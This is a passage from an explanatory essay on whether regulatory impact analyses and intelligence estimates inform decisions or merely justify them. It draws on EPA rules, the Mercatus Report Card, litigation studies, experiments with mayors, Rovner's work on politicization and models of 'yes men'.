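EPA's studies of the turbine rule and the vehicle repeal were regulatory impact analyses. US agencies have been writing these since 1981, so researchers have more to study than a few notorious cases. They have graded the analyses, followed rules through the courts and interviewed the economists who write them. A few have also run experiments, mostly outside Washington, on whether officials act on the evidence they are given.

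### What agencies have to write

President Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to analyze the benefits and costs of major rules, and Bill Clinton replaced his order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still sets the basic procedure. *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (Shrader and Mechanick, 2026) describes that procedure. An agency that expects a rule to have an economic effect of $100 million or more a year must identify the problem, compare several ways of dealing with it, and estimate the benefits and costs of each, in dollars where feasible. It may propose the rule only if it reasonably concludes that the benefits "justify" the costs. The benefits don't have to exceed the costs in dollars, so officials can consider effects that nobody has priced. In 2025 Donald Trump extended these duties to independent commissions, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission.

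Agencies are supposed to write the analysis while they draft the rule. Both then go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that inserted the appendix in EPA's vehicle study. The agency publishes the proposal, usually takes comments for at least 30 days, revises the rule and the analysis if necessary, and sends both back to the office before issuing the final version. In principle, an unfavorable result in the analysis could change the rule at any of these stages.

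Agencies proposed 14,795 rules between 2008 and 2013, and about 98 percent fell below the threshold for this analysis. Even above the threshold, the law may limit how much the analysis can affect the decision. Congress told EPA to set some air pollution limits without weighing costs against health benefits, and the courts have repeatedly upheld those instructions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026).

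Congress sometimes orders an agency to issue a rule, and the agency must then do so whatever its analysis finds. In 2008, Congress told the Department of Agriculture to inspect catfish processing plants, without holding a hearing on whether catfish were dangerous. According to Jerry Ellig's *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016), the department found only one salmonella outbreak in the previous 20 years that might have come from catfish. Its analysts then assumed that salmonella was as common in catfish as in chicken, and predicted that inspections would prevent more illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish.

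### The Clean Air Interstate Rule

EPA had more freedom in 2005, when it issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule. The rule capped sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants in the eastern United States and allowed plants to trade permits. EPA expected the rule to cut these emissions by 60 to 70 percent, cost billions of dollars a year and bring benefits of nearly $100 billion a year. *Reforming Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Harrington, Heinzerling and Morgenstern 2009) includes two assessments of EPA's study of the rule, one by a sceptic of cost-benefit analysis and one by a supporter.

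The sceptic was Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas. Critics on the left had long complained that economists and the White House used impact analyses to weaken or delay rules. Wagner (2009), in *The Clean Air Interstate Rule's Regulatory Impact Analysis*, found the opposite fault in this analysis, which she called "advocacy dressed up as policy analysis". She thought that EPA was promoting its decision when it should have been scrutinizing it, and that the study served mainly to defend the rule in court.

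Nathaniel Keohane, an economist who had moved from Yale to the Environmental Defense Fund, thinks much better of cost-benefit analysis than Wagner does. But according to Harrington and colleagues, he too concluded that EPA had made its decision on other grounds, and that the study only provided information about the consequences. This criticism is milder than Wagner's, because an accurate account of what a rule will do is of some use to citizens even if it comes too late to affect the rule.

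The study's contents support them both. EPA compared its rule only with the regulations already in force. It gave detailed estimates of emergency room visits for asthma and of children's respiratory symptoms, but didn't estimate ozone deaths or ecosystem damage, though preventing those could have been worth far more. It cited a study of ozone deaths but left the results out of its totals because no journal had formally accepted the study yet. These omissions made the rule look less beneficial, so EPA wasn't simply inflating the total. But when benefits exceed costs by more than ten to one, a stricter rule might be better still, and an analysis of only one option can't show whether it would be.

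Harrington and colleagues suggest that an agency might prefer to analyse only one option because, if a second turned out to have larger net benefits, officials would have to explain why they rejected it. Agencies do sometimes compare options. Resources for the Future points out that EPA's 2014 study of the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's proposed limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, reported net benefits for four options.

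EPA also issued a mercury rule in 2005, and its analysis left out an option that its own staff had been working on. In 2003 they had started on a standard that would have cut mercury from power plants by nearly 90 percent by about 2007. Top managers told them to stop and draft a trading scheme instead, which would not achieve its 70 percent cut until nearly 2030. The published analysis compared the trading scheme only with doing nothing, so readers couldn't tell that EPA had chosen between two plans. Harrington and colleagues take no position on which plan was better, since the stricter one would have cost much more. EPA adopted the trading scheme even though its own figures put the costs above the benefits.

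If EPA wrote the interstate study for the courts, the study didn't help much. In 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule after finding "more than several fatal flaws" in it, as the court recalled in a later case (D.C. Circuit, 2018). It soon agreed to leave the rule in force until EPA wrote a new one. The main flaws concerned whether the trading scheme complied with the Clean Air Act, so better estimates of asthma attacks would not have fixed them.

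### The Report Card on 130 rules

Ellig worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours less regulation. From 2009, its Regulatory Report Card project graded the analyses for all 130 rules from 2008–13 that had large economic effects and required or banned something. The project also graded the analyses for 40 rules from 2008 and 2009 that carried out spending or tax programmes, but stopped covering such rules because most of their analyses were much worse. The results below cover only the 130 rules.

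Two trained evaluators read each proposed rule and its analysis. They gave marks from 0 (little or no relevant content) to 5 (complete analysis with at least one best practice) for how well the agency showed that a problem existed, compared alternatives, estimated benefits and estimated costs. The four marks add up to a quality score out of 20. The average was 10.7, and the best analysis got 18. The evaluators also marked how well each agency explained its use of the analysis.

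| Finding | Rules, out of 130 |
|---|---|
| The agency gave money figures for both benefits and costs | 82 |
| It considered a wide range of alternatives reasonably thoroughly | 25 |
| It gave no significant evidence of the size, existence or cause of the problem | 62 |
| It explained reasonably thoroughly how the analysis affected a major decision | 29 |
| It did not explain how any part of the analysis affected a decision | 77 |

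The centre's politics matter less here than one might expect, because Ellig took the criteria from Clinton's order and the White House's guidance to agencies, and the project published its notes on every rule so that readers can check the scores. But a quarter of the quality score depends on whether the agency identified a market or government failure and traced its cause. People who want agencies to act quickly against a serious danger might give that less weight. The scores also cover only the analysis and the agency's explanation of it, so a rule that scores badly may still be a good one.

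The findings on use need the most care because, as Ellig says, the evaluators couldn't observe whether an analysis had influenced anyone. They could only read what the agency wrote about it after choosing what to propose. An agency could write that the analysis had led to its decision whether or not that was true.

Ellig replies that if agencies were inventing influence to please the White House, more of them would have claimed it. Most agencies made no claim, which limits how many claims could be false, but this doesn't show that the 29 thorough explanations were honest. Some agencies may also have used the analysis without saying so, because saying they relied on it would give opponents something to attack in court.

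The project graded proposed rules because Ellig thought that an analysis for a final rule usually comes too late to do anything but justify it. For example, the Food and Drug Administration's analysts didn't try to estimate the benefits of its animal feed rule while the agency was designing it. In the final version, they estimated the benefits at between $10.1 million and $138.8 million a year. Nearly all the evidence of harm to people was about pets and pet food, and Ellig argues that a rule covering only pet food would have cost much less. If the analysts had estimated the benefits earlier, somebody might have noticed that option.

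However, the Report Card grades only proposed rules, so it misses cases where an analysis was so discouraging that the agency dropped the idea before proposing a rule. Stopping a rule this way could be the strongest influence an analysis ever has.

### Does good analysis help in court?

Even an analysis that changed nobody's mind inside the agency might help the agency win a lawsuit. Carrigan, Ellig and Xie (2024), in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, tested this with the Report Card's scores for the 126 rules that agencies eventually made final. The analyses averaged 10.67 out of 20, and courts later overturned at least part of 23 rules. For 53 of the rules, agencies had explained how they used the analysis. This count is higher than the 29 above because it includes partial explanations.

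Across all the rules, the quality of the analysis had no clear relationship with the outcome in court. But among rules where the agency had explained its use of the analysis, each extra point of quality went with a 3.7 percentage point lower chance that a court would overturn part of the rule. The typical gap between a middling and a good analysis, about 2.8 quality points, went with a drop of 10.5 percentage points. That is a large drop, since courts overturned part or all of only 18 percent of all the rules. Quality made no difference where the agency hadn't explained its use of the analysis.

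Carrigan and colleagues think that an explanation draws the judges' attention to the analysis, so that they notice its faults or merits. Explaining a very bad analysis, one that scored 5 or less, seemed to make a rule more likely to lose in court. Similarly, most of the 25 senior officials Ellig had interviewed for an earlier study thought a good analysis helped an agency win, and several added that it helped more when the agency had actually used it.

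The result is plausible but fragile. Only 23 rules were overturned, and Carrigan and colleagues adjusted for about twenty other features of the rules and agencies, so a few cases could have a large effect on the estimates. They also counted unchallenged rules as having survived. Careful agencies may produce good analyses and also have careful lawyers, which could explain why their rules survive.

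The study also doesn't show that the 53 explanations were true. Carrigan and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that an agency will explain at length how it used an analysis only if it really relied on it. But their results give agencies a reason to claim they relied on a good analysis and to stay quiet about a terrible one. When a judge upholds a rule because its analysis is sound, the ruling doesn't show whether the analysis changed the agency's decision.

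Agencies occasionally admit that an analysis didn't matter. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), EPA defended limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants before the Supreme Court. It had estimated that the limits would cost $9.6 billion a year and bring annual benefits of at least $37 billion, mostly from reducing other pollutants. But it had decided to regulate without considering cost, and it conceded that the analysis had played no role in that decision, though it considered costs later when setting the limits. The Court ruled against EPA by five votes to four, despite the favourable analysis. All nine justices thought that agencies should normally consider costs if the law allows it.

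Judges don't seem to use economic analysis mainly to strike down regulation. Carrigan and colleagues cite an earlier review of cases in which a federal appeals court rejected some part of an agency's decision after a challenge to its economics. In 56 percent of them, the court's ruling suggested that the agency had regulated too little.

### Economists who arrive after the decision

The people who write the analyses can see how much those analyses influence decisions better than judges or graders can. In 2008 Richard Williams, a former Food and Drug Administration economist, published interviews with economists at federal agencies. Ellig and Fike (2016), in *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, cite the interviews as evidence that agencies often decide what to do first and then ask economists for a supporting analysis.

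Interviews like these can mislead, because economists who were ignored may be more eager to talk about it than their colleagues, and an economist may blame politics for what was really a reasonable disagreement about the law. Williams later worked at Mercatus and helped to grade rules for the Report Card, so the two sources aren't fully independent. But Wagner and Keohane, who don't share Mercatus's outlook, said much the same about the interstate rule.

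Harrington and colleagues describe how this can happen without anybody ordering a biased study. Mid-level staff often settle the main features of a rule early on, and other staff then start designing the monitoring, data collection and enforcement around them. The draft analysis is due to the agency's leaders only three weeks before their final review, and it is often late. If it shows that another design would be better, staff have already done months of work that depends on the current one. The town's engineers would be in the same position if they had already bought land for the levee when the analyst recommended sirens.

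The practice also occurs in Europe. Claire Dunlop and colleagues (2012) examined 31 impact assessments from Britain and the European Union and judged that officials had used about half of them in a perfunctory way, only because the procedure required it. Perfunctory use differs from using an assessment to argue for a policy, because the official isn't trying to persuade anyone.

### Rules that analysis changed

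The best-known American example of analysis changing policy is lead in petrol. The Reagan administration wanted less regulation, and in 1982 EPA considered relaxing its limits on lead. Its economists later estimated the effects of removing nearly all the lead. They counted the gains to children's health and the savings on repairs, since leaded fuel damaged engines and ruined the catalytic converters in cars built for unleaded. The benefits came to several times the cost. In 1985 EPA cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1.

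This case comes about as close to passing the counterfactual test as real cases do, because the administration had been leaning the other way. How much credit the economists deserve is still debatable, since new medical evidence about lead had been accumulating at the same time, and without it they would have had much less to count.

Richard Morgenstern, one of the editors of the 2009 volume, had published a collection of case studies of EPA analyses in 1997. Its contributors generally thought the analyses had improved the rules by making them cheaper or more beneficial. Many had taken part in the work they described, so they knew things outsiders didn't, but they also had a reason to think it had been worthwhile. Shrader and Mechanick, who believe that analysis does lead officials to better options, call the evidence for this anecdotal.

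Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock looked at the wider record in 2008 and, according to Renda's summary in *Law and Economics in the RIA World* (2011), found it hard to establish a clear link between economic analysis and the rules agencies issue. But analysis may have had small effects on final rules, and a small effect on a big rule can save a lot of money. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and an analysis costs $1 million, roughly what EPA has spent on a major one. If the analysis leads officials to drop a useless requirement that accounts for 1 percent of the rule's cost, it saves $10 million a year and pays for itself in about five weeks. So analysis could be well worth its cost even if it almost never stops a rule.

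The White House's review also changes rules. A 2003 study by Steven Croley, cited by Ellig and Fike, found that more rules changed during review than went through unaltered. But rules were more likely to change if interest groups had met the reviewers, so some of those changes may have been due more to lobbying than to economics. Other researchers found that the review had little systematic effect on how much rules achieved for their cost.

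Some of economists' largest successes happened outside this procedure and took much longer. Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the government should sell the right to use radio frequencies, and the United States held its first spectrum auctions in 1994. Economists had criticized the regulation of airline fares and routes for years before Congress abolished it in 1978. A study of individual documents and the rules attached to them would miss this kind of influence, which Weiss would have called enlightenment.

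### Experiments with mayors and cities

None of this evidence shows what an agency would have done without its analysis. An experiment can show this by giving evidence to some randomly chosen officials and not to others.

Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments in Brazil that covered 2,150 municipalities. In one, they offered mayors and other local officials the results of studies of programmes for young children. The officials were willing to give up tickets in a prize lottery to learn the results, and they changed their beliefs when they did. They valued large studies more than small ones, as a statistician would. But they didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, which is odd because where a study was done can affect whether its results apply to a Brazilian town.

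In the other experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session about research showing that reminder letters are a cheap way to get more taxpayers to pay on time. More than a year later, the researchers asked the municipalities whether they were sending the letters. Learning about the research had raised the chance that a municipality was sending them by 10 percentage points, or about a third.

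Chance decided who was invited, so the difference is unlikely to arise just because keen mayors both seek out research and send letters. But the policy was easy to adopt, since the letters cost little and hardly any mayor opposes collecting taxes that people already owe. In Pielke's terms this is a tornado question, because nearly everyone shares the goal. The experiment doesn't show whether a mayor who had promised a levee would drop it after a short session on the evidence for sirens.

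The results from American cities are less encouraging, even though the cities had produced the evidence themselves. Thirty cities had worked with a team of behavioural scientists to run 73 randomized trials of small changes to their letters and other messages, for example to get people to pay a bill or apply for a job. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos (2022) later asked the cities whether they were using the versions they had tested, and found that they were in 27 percent of cases.

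The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes cities kept after a trial. Whether the trial had altered a message the city was already sending mattered much more. Cities adopted 67 percent of the changes they had tested in existing messages, but only 12 percent of those they had tested in new ones. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos attribute this mainly to inertia. If a better sentence is already in the monthly water bill, the city only has to leave it there. To keep using a new postcard, somebody has to pay for the printing and remember to send it next year, and the official who ran the trial may have left by then.

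These cities had no obvious wish to ignore their own results, and most of the trials weren't on politically sensitive topics. So failing to act on an analysis is weak evidence that a government wanted it only for show.

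## What conditions turn advice into justification?

A mayor who dislikes a flood study can ignore it, and presidents and ministers are mostly free to do the same. Pressuring the analysts takes effort and causes a scandal if it comes out, so inertia can explain why officials ignore a good study but not why they would interfere with one. Researchers have proposed several conditions under which officials apply pressure anyway and analysts go along, and some of these conditions have much better evidence behind them than others.

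### A public promise that meets opposition

In his 2008 thesis, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (which became the 2011 book *Fixing the Facts*), Joshua Rovner tries to explain when intelligence agencies' advice turns into justification. He defines politicization as manipulating intelligence to reflect policy preferences. He thinks leaders do this when they have both publicly committed to a policy, which makes backing down politically damaging, and met opposition from a group that can defeat the policy or end their career, such as voters, the legislature or their own party.

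A leader who has promised a policy that others oppose wants everyone in government who knows about the subject to appear to agree. Intelligence agencies are especially valuable allies because they hold secrets and have a reputation for neutrality. The leader can no longer safely ignore a dissenting estimate, because opponents may get hold of it. If nobody opposes the policy, there is nobody to persuade, and a leader who hasn't promised anything can change course.

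Rovner's best evidence comes from Vietnam. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson asked for an analysis of the case for American intervention. The CIA's Board of National Estimates responded with a paper rejecting the domino theory, the idea that if South Vietnam fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. That undercut the main argument for fighting, but the White House ignored the paper and didn't ask anyone to rewrite it. Johnson had not yet committed to escalating the war, and early that year only 37 percent of Americans told Gallup they paid more than fleeting attention to Vietnam.

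By 1967 Johnson was running a huge war despite growing protest, and the White House was telling the public that the enemy was wearing down. The CIA then estimated the enemy force at perhaps twice the military's figure. This time the White House pressed the agency to accept the lower number, and it did. The president and the agency were the same as in 1964, so the comparison rules out many other explanations for the difference.

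President Richard Nixon also went from ignoring the CIA to pressing it. In 1969 he campaigned for a missile defence system, arguing that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy America's land-based missiles in a first strike. CIA analysts doubted this. As opposition in Congress grew, the administration pushed for changes to the estimate, and the agency's director, Richard Helms, deleted a paragraph after an aide to the defence secretary pointed out that it contradicted the secretary's public position. Rovner's last two cases are Bush and Blair before the Iraq war, who both pressed their intelligence agencies hardest when they faced doubters at home.

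President Gerald Ford fits Rovner's model less well. He got on with the CIA until 1976, when Ronald Reagan challenged him for the Republican nomination and attacked his policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Ford took a harder line and let a group of outside hawks, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of the Soviet Union. The model predicts direct pressure on the agency, which Ford never applied. Rovner explains that Ford meant to return to his old policy after the election and didn't want to damage the estimates he would need for it. That is plausible, but it means private intentions matter as well as public promises.

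Rovner tried to cover nearly every prominent case of politicization in the United States and Britain over forty years, so his cases mostly leave out leaders who made promises, met opposition and still left their analysts alone. George W. Bush may have been one of them in 2007. He was rallying other countries against Iran's nuclear programme when US intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had stopped work on a weapon in 2003. Warner (2019) writes in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* that Bush disliked the wording and wondered whether the analysts were trying to influence policy. But he expected the finding to leak, so he had it declassified. Pressuring analysts over another country's weapons would have been unusually risky four years after the invasion of Iraq.

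Analysts can also slant their work without pressure from above. From 1965 until mid-1970, CIA economists insisted that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, despite growing signs that it was. A CIA historian later interviewed people who had worked on the question. Warner recounts that some had been convinced the military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia, and were determined not to give it an excuse. Nixon would have welcomed the opposite finding, so pressure from leaders can't explain the economists' conclusion.

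### Answering to someone, before and after

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed laboratory experiments on how people think when they expect to justify themselves to others. This expectation made people more self-critical only if they had it before they formed an opinion and were unsure what the audience thought. It also helped if the audience was well informed and cared about accuracy and about how people had reached their judgments. People who had to answer for a choice they had already made mostly defended it.

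In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants knew that their answers would be anonymous. The rest expected to explain their views to another participant, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Half wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and the other half afterwards. Trained raters scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. Someone who only called the death penalty barbaric got a 1, and someone who also worried about letting terrible crimes go unpunished might get a 3.

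| Whom the participant expected to face | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in the most complex way when they expected to face a stranger and hadn't yet taken a position. Once they had taken one, expecting to face anyone made their thinking simpler. Participants who knew the listener's politics and hadn't yet taken a position shifted their views towards the listener's. On a 7-point scale where higher meant more liberal, they averaged 5.49 before a liberal and 4.37 before a conservative, while participants who answered to nobody averaged 4.80.

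Taking a position did not narrow people's thinking by itself, since the anonymous participants scored about the same before and after. Thinking narrowed when people had both a position and an audience. This resembles Rovner's account of presidents, in which both a promise and opponents had to be present. The similarity is encouraging, but the experiment asked people at a university for opinions on public issues, and their answers had no consequences. Even the best group averaged only about 2 out of 7 for complexity, and a complex view can still be wrong.

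Holding professionals accountable has mixed effects on how they use information. Edward Russo and colleagues found that auditors and salespeople distorted information in favour of whichever option was ahead, even before they had a decision to defend. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes–* (2000) reports that accountability reduced this distortion somewhat among the salespeople but not among the auditors. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to stress what the people they answered to would accept, even over more accurate information.

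These results make sense if people at work usually know what their bosses and clients think. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. The town's analyst already knows what the audience thinks, because she has read about the mayor's promise.

### An employer who wants the truth

An employer can get flattering advice without wanting it. The economist Canice Prendergast showed how in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). In the model, the employer can't see how hard an employee has worked, and can judge the employee's report only by comparing it with their own impression. An employee who has some idea what that impression is benefits from reporting something close to it.

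Suppose the mayor wants to know whether the annual chance of serious floods is 1 percent or 2 percent, and initially thinks both are equally likely. Suppose also that the mayor's own impression, from living by the river, is right 70 percent of the time, while an analyst who studies the records carefully is right 80 percent of the time and one who guesses is right half the time. The careful analyst will agree with the mayor 62 percent of the time and the guesser 50 percent. The mayor can therefore reasonably treat agreement as a sign of good work and promote analysts who agree.

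Now suppose the analyst overhears what the mayor thinks. The analyst can then agree every time by repeating it, without doing any analysis. If a careful, independent analyst agreed with the mayor, they would both be right about 90 percent of the time, but here the chance is still 70 percent because the mayor has only heard the same impression twice. This can happen without anyone asking for a false report, and the mayor may be pleased with the analyst and think them capable.

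The mayor could stop rewarding agreement, but then the analyst would have less reason to study the records. The employers in Prendergast's model face the same trade-off and may accept less effort in exchange for more honest reports. The problem is smaller when people soon find out who was right. A town can test a siren in one night and pay the engineer who correctly predicted its range, but it might wait fifty years to learn whether the analyst had the flood risk right.

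Prendergast's paper is theoretical, and the historical evidence for it is hard to interpret. In the American Civil War, the detective Allan Pinkerton gave General George McClellan ever larger estimates of the Confederate army, which suited McClellan's caution. Rovner notes that Pinkerton had political ambitions McClellan could have helped, but also a very bad method of counting soldiers. In the 1980s, some CIA analysts accused Robert Gates, then a senior manager, of passing on only hawkish assessments of the Soviet Union, and said that colleagues had begun guessing what would be acceptable. Gates and his defenders said the work he sent back was sloppy.

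An analyst's career often depends on an immediate superior. In 2015, analysts at US Central Command complained that officials were rewriting their assessments of the war against the Islamic State to make it look more successful. War on the Rocks noted that, as far as anyone knew, the alleged pressure came from the command's own intelligence managers, not from politicians. The Pentagon's inspector general could not substantiate the claim that managers had falsified intelligence, though many analysts believed the managers had distorted it.

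Betts (2025), in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, writes that CIA analysts used to be safer than most when they disagreed with policy. Other intelligence agencies usually sit inside a department with its own policies, such as Defense or State, so analysts there might damage their careers by disagreeing. The CIA has no parent department, but Betts thinks it has now lost its old autonomy. Still, analysts don't always give in to fear for their careers. The economists who were wrong about Sihanoukville refused for years to tell the White House what it wanted to hear, and the council that assessed Venezuela in 2025 kept its main conclusion despite pressure from its superiors.

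### Reasons for the record

American courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. This is meant to stop officials from acting on a whim. It also means that an official whose reason won't survive in court has to find another one and documents to support it.

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the next census would ask people whether they were citizens, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents from the resulting lawsuits showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against him because the stated reason "seems to have been contrived". Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted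 the agency's sincerity. If he was right, officials before Ross had little reason to expect that a court would overturn a properly documented decision because their stated reason was insincere.

The prospect of a lawsuit can make an agency more self-critical while it is still choosing between options. The agency usually can't tell which judges will hear its case, and people in Tetlock's experiment were most self-critical when they didn't know their audience's views. EPA expected scrutiny in the 1980s too, and its economists still produced an analysis of lead in petrol that moved the administration away from the option it had been leaning towards. But many agencies choose before doing the analysis, as their own economists complain, and an expected lawsuit then gives everyone a reason to defend the choice.

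Public demands for reasons can have the same effect even without a court. Blair published a dossier on Iraq although no law required it. Betts thinks that policymakers could be more relaxed about disagreement among analysts if it stayed secret, because opponents use leaked dissent against them. That is probably true, though secrecy would also hide the pressure from outsiders. Betts doesn't expect more secrecy, since people leak most when political fights are most bitter.

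### Too little time

An analyst in a hurry will compare fewer options and is more likely to reuse an old conclusion than to test it. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran, observes in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* that contentious subjects usually bring more requests and shorter deadlines. So analysts have the least time to check their work when officials care most about the answer. This also makes the effect of haste hard to separate from that of political pressure. US intelligence agencies hurried their 2002 estimate on Iraq, but the political fight that shortened the deadline also created a demand for certainty.

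Deadlines probably make it easier to get a weak argument accepted, but they don't give anyone a reason to make one, and rushed work can hold up. American agencies assessed Russia's interference in the 2016 election in the last weeks of the Obama administration. In 2025, CIA director John Ratcliffe declassified a review of that assessment and called the review proof of manipulation. According to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, an opinion piece critical of Ratcliffe, the review described a hurried process with unusual involvement by agency heads but did not reject the finding that Russia had interfered. A House Intelligence Committee report released the same month was much harsher about how the assessment's writers had handled evidence. Work can also go badly wrong without time pressure, as it did with the railways and tunnels whose promoters had years to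 estimate their costs.

### More science, more ammunition

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that research can intensify a bitter dispute. Nature is complicated, and different disciplines study different parts of it with different methods. Pielke quotes Sarewitz as saying that after enough research on a subject like climate change, people with quite different values can each find a set of "scientifically legitimated facts" that suits them. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity" because the trouble comes from having a great deal of sound knowledge.

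The town could easily end up in this position. An engineer might show that the levee would hold back most floods, an ecologist that it would dry out a wetland downstream, an economist that house prices would rise, and a sociologist that neighbours who move away after a buyout lose touch with each other. All four may be right, but the council can't learn from their studies how much a wetland matters compared with a neighbourhood. People can cite any of the studies as a respectable way to avoid arguing about that question, and a fifth study would probably just give one side another to cite.

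More research can also increase uncertainty. One of Sarewitz's examples is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. Safety depended partly on how much water would seep through the rock. Early studies suggested that very little would, but as scientists gathered more data, their estimates rose and became harder to reconcile. The added research made the argument harder to settle, even though scientists knew more about the mountain.

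Sarewitz's argument is weaker for narrow questions that one piece of evidence can answer. The two sides in the Sihanoukville dispute argued over cargo estimates, but their underlying disagreement was about widening the war. After five years, Cambodian officers who had overthrown their ruler, Prince Sihanouk, gave the Americans proof that the arms had come through the port, and the CIA economists changed their conclusion. The proof settled the question about the cargo, but not whether the United States should have been fighting in Cambodia, which its troops had already entered.

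### Agencies that need to look expert

Boswell's migration network, with its late studies and glossy brochures, showed that findings may matter little to an agency that wants research mainly to look competent. But an agency that depends on its reputation for expertise also has a reason to resist pressure. The CIA's estimates can help leaders justify a policy only while people believe them, and Rovner points out that leaders weaken this credibility when they repeatedly use intelligence to support their policies in public. An agency head who wants to protect that credibility over the next decade may therefore refuse a president who wants help with the next vote. That concern doesn't guarantee a refusal, however, since Helms gave way in 1969.

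### How close should analysts and decision-makers be?

When analysts know what the people they advise want and depend on them for their careers, the obvious precaution is to keep the two groups apart. Sherman Kent favored this. In 1946 he resigned from the State Department after it broke up his research unit and sent the analysts to work for its policy bureaus. According to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent believed that good management could deal with most of the problems this caused, such as bosses who waste analysts' time on trivial questions. But he thought only a separate institution could keep analysts from bending their findings to suit those bosses.

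Yet Kent conceded that being too far from policymakers was the greater danger, because they would ignore analysts who didn't understand their problems. He wanted analysts to keep asking policymakers for guidance. His successors, and Kent himself in later years, emphasized independence and somewhat neglected guidance. The CIA moved from central Washington to the Virginia suburbs in the early 1960s, and many of its analysts assumed that policymakers would read their work if it was good. When Gates told analysts in the 1980s to get "down in the trenches" with policymakers, some of the experienced analysts Davis taught cited Kent as a reason not to.

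Richard Betts, who wrote *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), thinks analysts' isolation from policymakers has done more damage than closeness to them. The usual problem at the top of government, he wrote in a passage quoted by The American Interest (2007), is "less often the misuse of intelligence than the non-use". The magazine's reviewer, who had helped run the estimates process, agreed. The reviewer said that analysts suffered badly if colleagues thought they had joined the president's team, but not if they were irrelevant, and that too many of their reports answered questions nobody had asked. The political scientist Robert Jervis likewise said that it is easy to keep intelligence pure when it is irrelevant.

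Betts even defends a mild form of politicization, in which analysts choose their questions and present their answers in ways that engage policymakers' concerns but never let policy preferences determine their judgments. He recognizes that being close to policymakers has risks. Betts writes that George Tenet, who ran the CIA before the Iraq war and saw Bush constantly, "may have strayed too far from the Kent model".

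Distance between analysts and policymakers can cause suspicion as well as irrelevance. Nixon blamed the CIA for helping John F. Kennedy beat him in 1960 and thought it was full of liberals. Rovner describes a loop in which leaders who expect analysts to undermine them look for a more agreeable answer, the analysts see this as manipulation, and each side trusts the other less. People who rarely meet may also misread an honest question. Davis notes that an analyst who gives something a one-in-four chance will usually call it unlikely and move on. A policymaker may think that chance is well worth another look, and asking for one can feel like pressure to the analyst.

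Rovner doubts that the distance between intelligence agencies and policymakers explains much about politicization. Johnson ignored the CIA in 1964 and pressured it in 1967, though the agency was no closer to the White House. British intelligence works more closely with ministers than American intelligence does with the president, but both governments overstated the case on Iraq in much the same way.

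Kent still had a point that analysts learn from being close to decision-makers. In the example of the mayor and the flatterer, the analyst could cheat only after overhearing the mayor's opinion, and an analyst across town would have had to study the records. But the distant analyst might have studied the wrong river without being told which one was flooding. Decision-makers tend to reveal the question they need answered and the answer they hope for in the same conversation, so an analyst who stays away to avoid hearing the answer will probably miss the question too. Distance also doesn't keep analysts from knowing which answer would be welcome once the mayor has promised a levee in the newspaper.

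## What can a decision-maker learn from analysis written to persuade?

Suppose the council assumes that the analyst knew about the mayor's promise and wrote the study to win support for a levee. The council could ignore the study, but it would lose any true facts about the river in it. If it accepts every fact at face value, the analyst can lead it to almost any conclusion by choosing which facts to include.

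The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published two essays on this problem in 2007. In *The Bottom Line*, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one of them holds a diamond. Nobody can look inside, but there are signs, such as a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have than empty ones. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that point to B and leaves out any that point to A. A curious person lists the signs on both boxes, calculates the probability, and then writes at the bottom that there is an 85 percent chance the diamond is in B.

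If the signs had been different, the curious person would have written a different number, but the clever arguer would have written the same sentence. The arguer's sentence is therefore evidence only of who paid more, though even that could tell a buyer something if owners with a good case are more willing to hire an arguer. This is the same counterfactual test, applied to the person who wrote the analysis instead of the person who made the decision.

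But box B does have a blue stamp, whoever pointed it out. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky asks how much the stamp should count when it is filtered evidence, meaning that someone chose what to show before it reached the reader. A buyer who hears about the stamp has to consider both that box B has one and that this particular arguer chose to mention it.

### Three favourable studies

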